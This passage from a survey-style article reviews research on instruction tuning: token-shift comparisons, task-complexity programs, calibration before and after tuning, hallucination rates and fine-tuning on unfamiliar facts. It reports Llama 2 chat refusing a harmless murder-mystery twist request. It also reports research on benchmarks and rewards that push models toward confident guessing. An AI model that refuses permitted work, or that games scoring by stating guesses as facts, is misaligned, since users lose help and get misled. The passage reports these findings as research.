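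Four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the responses and looked for their origins. They linked 87 per cent of 1,000 such phrases from fully tuned models to a training example about a related concept, compared with 13.9 per cent of 500 phrases from LoRA models. Ghosh and colleagues call these links causal, but the figures depend on the experts' judgement of what counts as related. A large dataset contains many common phrases, so some matches will be accidental. Removing the suspected examples and retraining the model would give stronger evidence of causation.

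The length of the training responses also contributed to errors. A Llama model fully tuned on LIMA's long answers often began correctly and then added false details, apparently to reach the usual length. When Ghosh and colleagues tuned the model again on responses that GPT-4 had shortened, its answers became less detailed but more accurate, and human evaluators found fewer invented facts. A model can learn a style of long answers without the knowledge to support it, and this increases its errors.

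Ghosh and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same learning rate, but Thinking Machines later found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher. The LoRA models may have changed so little partly because they were undertrained, which would also explain why 326 times as much data had no effect. The finding that a lightly tuned model answered more accurately still holds, but it may depend on the amount of training rather than on LoRA itself.

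The researchers limit their conclusions to general-purpose datasets and say that specialised training may add knowledge or skills. Their best models scored below Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B. They attribute the gap to RLHF or better data, so their results may apply more to the open datasets of 2023 than to instruction tuning at its best.

### The shortest program that reaches a given score

Token comparisons depend on the particular responses being compared. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed a different measure, task complexity, which asks how much information someone must add to a model to get a given score. They define it as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it has access to the model's weights:

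C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on task T, using θ, is at least δ }

Here P is a program, T is the task, δ is the target score, and θ stands for the model's weights. If a model needs only a short program to reach the target score, most of the information for the task is already in its weights. The definition does not count the weights or standard software libraries.

No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that work. The true complexity may be lower than their figures but can't be higher. They built three types of program:

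- A data program contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. The model does the compression, and a token to which it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10. Text that the model already predicts well therefore adds little to the program.
- An adapter program stores the finished matrices from LoRA, in some versions at reduced precision.
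- A prompt program stores a compressed prompt, such as a set of worked examples, and leaves the weights alone. One version is based on URIAL.

Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, data programs at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest. Without a program, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 solved 72.2 per cent with a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, and 78.4 per cent with a program of 151 kilobytes.

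The smaller base models needed more information to reach their highest scores. Olmo 3 7B reached its highest GSM8K score, 67.6 per cent, with a program of about 600 kilobytes, and its highest score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, with about 3 megabytes. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its highest GSM8K score. That is about the space needed to store all its weights, so the program probably contains a complete set of new weights. Its size is a very loose upper limit on the information that the task requires.

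The final versions of Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3, after all their later training, needed far shorter programs. Programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved their scores. They also scored higher than the base models. SmolLM3 reached 82.8 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 58.4 for its base version. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the later training of both models included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain these results. The weights would then already contain some of the information that the program otherwise has to supply.

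Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis can point out that pretraining used terabytes of data, while a program of half a kilobyte was enough to draw out most of a large model's mathematical ability. Pretraining is also clearly necessary, since Olmo 3 7B with randomly initialised weights never scored above 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, however long the program. Critics can point out that smaller base models needed megabytes or more to reach their best scores, and that the final versions scored higher. Vergara-Browne and colleagues read the results as support for the hypothesis. But their definition sets no program length or score at which the hypothesis fails, so they report the whole trade-off between the two.

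The dispute is therefore partly about which point on that curve matters. A developer who wants a usable model from a short prompt will care about the first kilobyte, while one who wants the highest score will care about the rest. The length of a program also does not measure the work of finding it. The researchers measure only the final program, so a carefully chosen prompt counts as short even if someone tried thousands of others first.

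Counting changed weights would give a very different answer. Other researchers have compressed the weight changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per weight, which comes to 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. Fine-tuning on the GSM8K training set can alter every one of those weights, but the dataset itself takes only about 30 million bits, a hundredth as many.

### Whether tuned and base models succeed at the same tasks

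Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, asked whether tuning lets a model do tasks that its base model can't do even when given worked examples. They tuned 90 models, starting from Llama 2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B. The standard tuning data were 20,000 examples from 37 of FLAN's tasks. The table gives results for Llama 2 13B, averaged over three training runs.

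| Test | In the tuning data? | Base, no examples | Base, worked examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | Yes | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| MNLI (inference) | Yes | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| QNLI (inference) | Related tasks only | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | Related tasks only | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | No | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
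| Logical deduction | No | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | No | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |

On tasks unlike the tuning data, the tuned model was slightly less accurate than the base model given worked examples, but it was far more accurate on tasks in the tuning data. The two models' accuracy was significantly correlated across all the tests. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do, and that the tuning data also has some influence.

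A correlation is weak evidence for such a limit, because some tests are harder than others and the scores of two quite different models would probably be correlated too. The individual scores are more useful, and they agree with FLAN's results on TriviaQA and translation, where tuning gave about the same scores as worked examples. But on QNLI, where guessing gives 50 per cent, worked examples didn't improve the base model's score, while the tuned model gained 10 points. QNLI wasn't in the tuning data, though other inference tasks were. Tuning can evidently improve performance on a related task where examples in the prompt don't help, as it did for FLAN on ANLI R1.

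The way answers were scored also affected the results. Mistral 7B scored 62.3 per cent on GSM8K with worked examples but 1.9 per cent after standard tuning. The researchers report that the tuned model often added extra text, which made its answers hard to score. This kind of failure reflects the format of the answers and is weak evidence about mathematical ability.

### Changes inside the model

Chopra looked at activations, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Chopra tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, which was already instruction-tuned, separately on inference, mathematics, refusals and tool use, with up to 2,000 examples of each.

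Chopra compared the model's activations before and after tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was at least 0.96 in all three layers examined. This suggests that tuning barely changed the model.

Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them into a small number of active features. Researchers can often describe a feature in words, such as "computer code" or "apology". The similarity of these features fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer after tuning on inference. A similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, and 0.557 to about 56 degrees. The same training therefore looks like a much larger change when measured by features than by the activations themselves.

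Neither figure measures how much the model's behaviour changed. The autoencoder was trained on the model before the extra tuning, so it may describe the new activations less well. It also turns a feature on only when a signal passes a threshold, so a tiny change near that threshold can turn the feature on or off.

Other findings in the study are less secure. Chopra infers that training on refusals affected early layers most, from counts of 30 features that switched on or off in an early layer and 10 in a late one. But the method takes the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts show only that it found three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. The claim that tuning on mathematics and inference disturbs features for computer code is also based on small samples of 10 or 20 features.

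*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) offers some evidence about which training stage changes a model internally. It examined how sensitive models are, at each position, to text split into tokens in an unusual way. In OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the pattern of sensitive positions changed mainly between the base model and the SFT version, and later stages largely kept the new pattern. Overall sensitivity stayed the same in OLMo 2, rose in Olmo 3 and fell in Tülu 3, so SFT had no consistent effect on it.

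### Why a few changed tokens can matter

Each token a model writes becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose that at each position, a base model has a 98 per cent chance of choosing the same token as a tuned model, independently of the other positions. The chance that it would write the same 100-token reply is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Real choices aren't independent, but one different token can still change the rest of the reply.

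The words that tuning shifts most often include "sorry" and "cannot", which can decide whether the user gets an answer. When Lin and colleagues asked for a twist in a murder mystery, the chat version of Llama 2 70B refused, treating the request as harmful. The base model, prompted with URIAL, suggested ten twists. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model may easily predict most of what follows, so a count of shifted tokens would show only a small change.

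*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In one version, the predicted probabilities barely changed at more than 98 per cent of token positions. The researchers then had the base model solve competition mathematics problems, but let the RLVR model choose the token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. On the 2024 AIME, replacing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4 per cent, raised accuracy from 8 to more than 25 per cent, which matched the RLVR model. Replacing about 29 of the RLVR model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to about 8 per cent.

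Even where the two models' predictions differed strongly, the RLVR model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 90 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues' method would therefore class most of these tokens as unshifted or marginal, although together they tripled the model's accuracy.

This pattern came from reinforcement learning. When the team tuned the same base model with SFT instead, its predictions changed at many more positions and throughout the response, much as Ghosh and colleagues had found for full fine-tuning. More change didn't mean better answers in Ghosh and colleagues' study either, since the fully tuned models departed further from the base model than the LoRA models did and made more factual errors.

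## Accuracy and confidence before and after tuning

OpenAI used two measurements to support its claim that the final InstructGPT model makes up facts less often than GPT-3. On these measurements, the SFT version made up far less than GPT-3 in tasks like summarising but scored no better on TruthfulQA.

### Invented content and TruthfulQA

For the first measurement, labellers marked whether each output contained information that was not in the text in the prompt. TruthfulQA instead has 817 questions with no accompanying text, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

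| Model | Outputs with invented content (%, lower is better) | TruthfulQA score (%, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4 | 22.4 |
| SFT version | 7.8 | 20.6 |
| InstructGPT, after RLHF | 17.2 | 41.3 |

These figures combine three model sizes. Ouyang and colleagues give the final model's rate of invented content as 21 per cent rather than 17.2, but the SFT version has the lowest rate by either figure. SFT therefore produced the whole reduction, and RLHF reversed part of it. Labellers preferred the final model's outputs to the SFT version's, so their overall preference was a poor guide to invented content.

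Some of the content GPT-3 invented may have had little to do with its factual knowledge. GPT-3 often continues a prompt instead of following it, so when asked to summarize an article, it might add unrelated text, which would count as invented content. Training the model to write a summary and then stop would lower the rate of invented content without changing its factual knowledge.

Despite the lower rate, the final model still scored below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP, two tests that ask questions about a supplied passage. The largest SFT model's score without examples fell from 64.3 to 57.7 on SQuADv2 and from 27.5 to 15.8 on DROP. Both tests measure word overlap with a short reference answer, so longer answers could explain some of the loss.

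Keeping to a supplied text is a different skill from recalling facts. If an article gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, a summary that repeats the error is false but has no invented content by the labellers' definition. Replacing it with the right year from the model's memory would count as a hallucination. A model can learn to keep to the source from good example summaries without learning any facts about the subject.

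TruthfulQA comes closer to testing recall, but an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true, so Ouyang and colleagues also reported the share of answers that were both true and informative. With six example questions and answers in the prompt, SFT raised the largest model's share of true answers from 28.4 to 51.5 per cent. The share of true and informative answers rose only from 25.1 to 27.1 per cent, so nearly all the extra true answers were uninformative.

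The final model did much better, with 68.9 per cent of answers both true and informative. However, these scores came from automatic graders. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains from RLHF. In human evaluations, the improvement over GPT-3 was "small but significant", although the smallest version of the final model did slightly worse.

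The final model also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before adding that no hard evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few training prompts contained false premises. The model sometimes hedged on simple questions, perhaps because the researchers had told labellers to reward humility.

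### Why raters miss factual errors

In 2023, developers were tuning weaker open models on the responses of stronger proprietary ones to copy their abilities cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that crowd workers rated these imitation models' outputs as competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted automatic tests showed that tuning closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover heavily. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy.

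A rater can see at once whether a reply is relevant, well organised and confident in tone. Checking a date or a dosage takes a separate search, and a rater who doesn't know the answer has no reason to suspect that a fluent reply is wrong. Tuning changes the visible features quickly, as the comparisons of token choices showed. Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. GPT-4o strongly preferred the LIMA-tuned model even though it solved far fewer mathematics problems.

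Agreement between raters does little to guard against factual errors. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, but raters who all prefer fluent replies can agree in choosing a false one.

The results on imitation come from the models and datasets of early 2023. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* said that a better base model or a very large amount of imitation data could close the gap, and developers have since had both. Nemotron-Cascade 2 trained on millions of responses from stronger models, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead in mathematics after other models were given extra training. But those successes are in reasoning, where a model can work out an answer it hasn't memorised, which it can't do for a fact such as an obscure person's date of birth.

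### Expected calibration error

Accuracy scores don't take account of how confident the model was in each answer. This matters to users, who can double-check a doubtful answer but may well rely on one that the model presents as certain. Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90 per cent and 90 to 100 per cent, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

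ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, summed over bins m

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets six right. The gap between its accuracy and its confidence is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30, and if these are its only answers, its expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0.30. If it then gives ten more answers with 60 per cent confidence and again gets six right, these answers have no gap. The ECE over all twenty answers is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

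A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. On four-option questions, a model that gives every option a probability of 25 per cent and is right a quarter of the time has an ECE of zero. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time at 90 per cent confidence has the same gap of 0.30 as one that is right 90 per cent of the time at 60 per cent confidence.

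Studies also differ in how they measure confidence. Some use the probability the model assigns to an answer, and others prompt the model to state its confidence. The two measures can give very different results for the same model.

### Calibration before and after tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their released instruct versions on MMLU, using each model's probabilities for all four options as its confidence. With the same prompt for both versions, the instruct models were on average 3.7 percentage points more accurate, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.193, compared with 0.062 for the base models. Putting the question in the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE to 0.220.

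The change varied a lot between models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, also got worse on average, even though accuracy rose. The gain in accuracy isn't good evidence that the models knew more facts, because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise MMLU scores by more than this.

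This comparison can't show the effect of SFT alone, because released instruct models have usually been through several training stages. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* by tuning three base models themselves. They tested the models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, GlobalMMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-ProX in 29. Their main results cover two tuning datasets, which gives 12 combinations of model, benchmark and dataset to compare.

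ECE rose in ten of the 12, including all six on GlobalMMLU. In the worst case, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 32.6 to 37.2 per cent while its ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317. The two exceptions were both Mistral 7B on MMLU-ProX, where ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 as accuracy rose. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, tuning made a model more confident but no more accurate.

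The loss function may be part of the cause. The usual loss is lowest when the model gives the target token a probability of 1, however uncertain the answer is. Huang and colleagues tried label smoothing, which sets the target probability for that token a little below 1 and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the ECE of the Gemma model in the worst case fell from 0.317 to 0.044, while accuracy stayed almost the same (37.0 per cent). Smoothing lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons. SFT can evidently harm calibration, but how much depends on how developers do it.

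Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, found a less consistent pattern. They tested calibration on 500 voice-assistant commands. For each command, the models had to write which of 60 purposes it had, such as asking about an alarm. In eight pairs of base and instruct models, the instruct version had a higher ECE in five and a lower one in three. ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B.

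### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models doesn't explain the different results, because the same instruct model can be better calibrated than its base version in one test and worse in another. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. When confidence was measured by the probability of the chosen answer, the instruct versions had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) in all nine comparisons. When the models were asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the instruct versions had a lower ECE in six of the nine.

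| Model pair | Test and measure of confidence | Base ECE | Tuned ECE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU, probability of chosen answer | 0.044 | 0.213 | Proskurina and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU, stated percentage | 0.408 | 0.298 | Proskurina and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Voice commands, probability of written answer | 0.173 | 0.066 | Ganesh and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU, probabilities of all four options | 0.066 | 0.118 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
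| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU, probability of chosen answer | 0.005 | 0.059 | Proskurina and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU, stated percentage | 0.166 | 0.237 | Proskurina and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Voice commands, probability of written answer | 0.396 | 0.329 | Ganesh and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | GlobalMMLU, probabilities of all options | 0.023 | 0.073 | Huang and colleagues |

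On multiple-choice tests, the evaluator compares the probabilities of a few fixed answers. In the test with voice commands, the model writes its answer freely, and the measure of confidence is the probability of the whole answer. That probability depends on the wording as well as on the model's certainty about the answer. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

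A base model may also put much of its probability on other ways to continue the prompt, which would make it look underconfident. Tuning concentrates the probability on valid answers, which could bring measured confidence closer to accuracy. Ganesh and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they warn that their measure is approximate and depends on answer length. They also point out that a very inaccurate model can get a low ECE if it is consistently unconfident. Their result is a good reason not to assume that tuning always harms calibration, but it is weaker evidence about factual questions than the multiple-choice results are.

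### Stated confidence

In a study by Proskurina and colleagues, the confidence that Llama 3.1 8B gave as a percentage hardly depended on how hard the questions were. It averaged 47 to 49 per cent on each of the three benchmarks before tuning and 90 to 92 per cent after. The tuned version's accuracy was 82 per cent on ARC-Easy (school science questions), 76 per cent on CommonsenseQA and 68 per cent on MMLU. The tuned Mistral 7B's stated confidence was also much the same on every benchmark, at 92 to 94 per cent. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B's varied more, but not in line with its accuracy. It was 69 per cent on MMLU and only 39 per cent on CommonsenseQA, where the model got more questions right.

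On ARC-Easy, Llama's accuracy was 82 per cent both before and after tuning, but its stated confidence rose from 49 to 90 per cent. Because 90 is closer to 82, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.330 to 0.085. On MMLU, stated confidence rose from 48 to 92 per cent, which left it further from the model's accuracy than before tuning, so ECE rose. The lower ECE on ARC-Easy therefore doesn't show that the model had become better at judging which of its answers were right.

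Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence, but in each of the four options separately. ECE rose in all six pairs, whether the models gave a percentage or chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Three-quarters of the options are wrong, so a model that states high confidence in almost any answer does badly in this test. The same model can do well if researchers ask only about its own answers and most of those are right.

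The chat template separately affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave tuned models the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers measured it. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 to 26 points on average. Developers can therefore remove some of the overconfidence in chat by changing how they ask for the model's confidence, without retraining it.

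Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that a model's activations can contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, to predict how often the base version of Qwen2.5-7B would answer each question correctly. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. A second probe could predict the confidence percentage the model would state, but it used an almost unrelated direction in the activations (cosine similarity below 0.04).

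Stated confidence averaged about 88 per cent by default in the tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Miao and Ungar changed this by adding a confidence direction taken from the base model to the tuned model's activations. The Llama model's stated confidence ranged from 11 to 96 per cent, depending on the strength and sign of the addition. They then built a system that adjusts the stated confidence to match the model's internal estimate of accuracy, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

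A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but doesn't show that the model uses it when it answers. Still, this result and the nearly constant percentages from the tuned Llama and Mistral models together suggest that a model's stated confidence can be largely a habit of wording.

### How often current models guess

ECE doesn't show whether a model will decline to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, counts this separately. Its hallucination rate is

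incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent, although it got only 10 per cent of all the questions wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon both have a rate of 4 per cent, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is above 50 per cent. This can be calculated from Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy, which is the highest at 79 per cent, and its net score of 67, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It therefore answered about 12 of every 100 questions wrongly, more than half of the 21 that it didn't get right.

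A model can have a low rate because it often declines to answer, rather than because it has much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent. Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly but still often guesses when it lacks the answer. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs more correct answers or fewer false ones.

Guessing rates have also changed quickly. In April 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 17 per cent, for a version of Grok 4.20. Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 88 per cent. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new rates aren't strictly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain a fall from 88 to 4 per cent between two generations of Google's models.

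All these assistants are instruction-tuned, so whether a model has been tuned is a poor predictor of how often it will guess. The differences may come from the training responses, which can encourage guessing if they state facts that the base model never learned, or from later training stages that reward or penalise declining to answer. The published rates are for finished models only, so they can't show which stage is responsible.

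## Experiments that vary the facts in the training responses

A training response can state a fact that the base model never learned, and fine-tuning still trains the model to reproduce it. To find out what models learn from such examples, researchers have sorted facts by whether the base model can recall them, then varied how many unfamiliar facts the training responses contain.

### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

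John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, argued in a 2023 talk that training a model to imitate answers can teach it to make things up. Goldberg (2023) explained the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The argument applies to questions that a model has to answer from memory, such as "What are common causes of flu?"

If the base model can already recall the correct answer to a factual question, training on that answer strengthens a useful habit of answering from what it has learned. If the model can't recall it, it might memorise this one answer, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful. Or it might learn more generally to write a plausible answer whether or not it has the information. Developers want tuning to generalise, but here that would mean learning to guess. They can't easily leave out questions the base model can't answer,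 because they don't know which facts it has learned.

Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had already traced the problem to demonstrators who know more than the model. Someone who has looked up a date can state it with confidence, and a model that imitates the sentence learns the confidence without the knowledge. Goldberg adds that copying another model's answers has the same flaw. The two models have learned different facts, so the imitating model may make up facts it hasn't learned and decline questions it could have answered.

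Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that InstructGPT's SFT version made up much less information than GPT-3. But that result came from tasks like summarising, where the prompt supplies the facts, and Goldberg thinks supervised training works well for those. The second was that when fine-tuning changes all the weights, the model may learn the new facts, as it does in pretraining. Experiments have since tested this second objection.

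Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the problem is wider than SFT. In their account, base models already make false statements where they can't tell them from true ones, and models continue to do so after further training because most benchmarks reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that declines to answer when unsure. If the test deducted half a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would be worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, and declining would be better. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding more tests for hallucination would leave the incentive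 to guess in place.

Training on unfamiliar facts could make a model forget facts it used to recall, or make it answer questions it never had the knowledge to answer. Schulman's argument predicts the second effect. The two effects need different tests, since fine-tuning can't make a model forget a fact that the base model never learned.

### Errors that grow as a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used short questions about people, places and works, and began by measuring which ones PaLM 2-M, a Google base model, could already answer. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples. With each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 more sampled according to its probabilities. They used these 170 answers to place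 the question in one of four categories.

| Category | The base model's answers | Example | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer is right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24 |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23 |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random draws are right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17 |
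| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36 |

Gekhman and colleagues then tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, going through each set up to 50 times. The test questions were about other people and places. After tuning, the model could answer almost none of the test questions that it couldn't answer before, so a fall in test accuracy meant that it was now getting wrong some questions it could have answered before. The experiment therefore measures forgetting, or at least a loss of access to known facts.

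The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference. With further training, the model learned them too, and test accuracy fell. A linear formula described the results well:

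accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

Here K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, the formula implies that learning all of that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from a peak of 43.0 per cent to 38.8 per cent at the end.

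So the model can learn new facts from fine-tuning, as the second objection to Schulman's argument suggested, but it learns them slowly and gets worse at recalling facts it already knew. Goldberg's view that memorising a single answer is harmless doesn't extend to memorising thousands. In the most extreme case, a model tuned only on unknown facts got 95.6 per cent of the highly known test questions right at its peak and 55.8 per cent after 50 passes.

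Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds that the model had trained on. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers with no basis in its stored facts. Their test can't distinguish this habit from damage to those facts.

Tuning on maybe-known facts gave a peak accuracy of 43.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for tuning only on highly known facts. The gain came mostly from maybe-known test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1 to 69.9 per cent. This complicates the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the choice of training facts affected more than style. Pretraining supplied nearly all the knowledge, but that choice affected how much of it the model could use.

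These results come from one model and one-line answers. The harm appeared only after very long training, past the point where a developer who monitored accuracy would have stopped.

### The answer a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at questions that the base model couldn't answer, which makes their study a more direct test of Schulman's argument. They reasoned that when a model has no useful associations for a question, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. The best it can do is a single "blind guess" that ignores the question:

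P* = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

where sᵢ is the target response for example i and L is the loss. In SFT, P* is simply the mix of answers found in the unfamiliar examples. If half of them have the answer B and half C, the best blind guess gives each of those letters a probability of 50 per cent.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, this was true only of questions familiar to the model, and the answers to unfamiliar questions were all B or C. Both tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

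An experiment on TriviaQA compared three versions of a model. The first was trained to give the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but they were not specifically on unfamiliar questions, and it declined at about the same rate however familiar the test question was. A model therefore learns when to decline only if the refusals in its training data are matched to the questions it doesn't know.

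Goldberg argued that developers need reinforcement learning to get truthful answers, because it penalises made-up ones. Kang and colleagues found that whether it discourages made-up answers depends on the reward. They gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. When declining also scored −3, the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions, and when declining scored 0, it learned to decline. A reward model, the network that scores answers in RLHF, also learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct in general when all the unfamiliar answers in its training data were correct.

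These experiments support the mechanism that Schulman described, but they weaken the conclusion that supervised training can't avoid it. SFT taught the model to decline questions once the researchers had estimated what the base model knew. Their estimates relied on short questions with a single correct answer, and ordinary instruction data are much harder to sort by what the model knows.

### New facts that interfere with old ones

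Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) returned to forgetting in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* to find out what causes it. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before tuning, so their results don't cover questions it already got wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts of the same kinds.

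| Training | New facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none in the data | 95.8 |
| Known and new facts, standard SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Known and new facts, best LoRA setting | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Known and new facts, self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |

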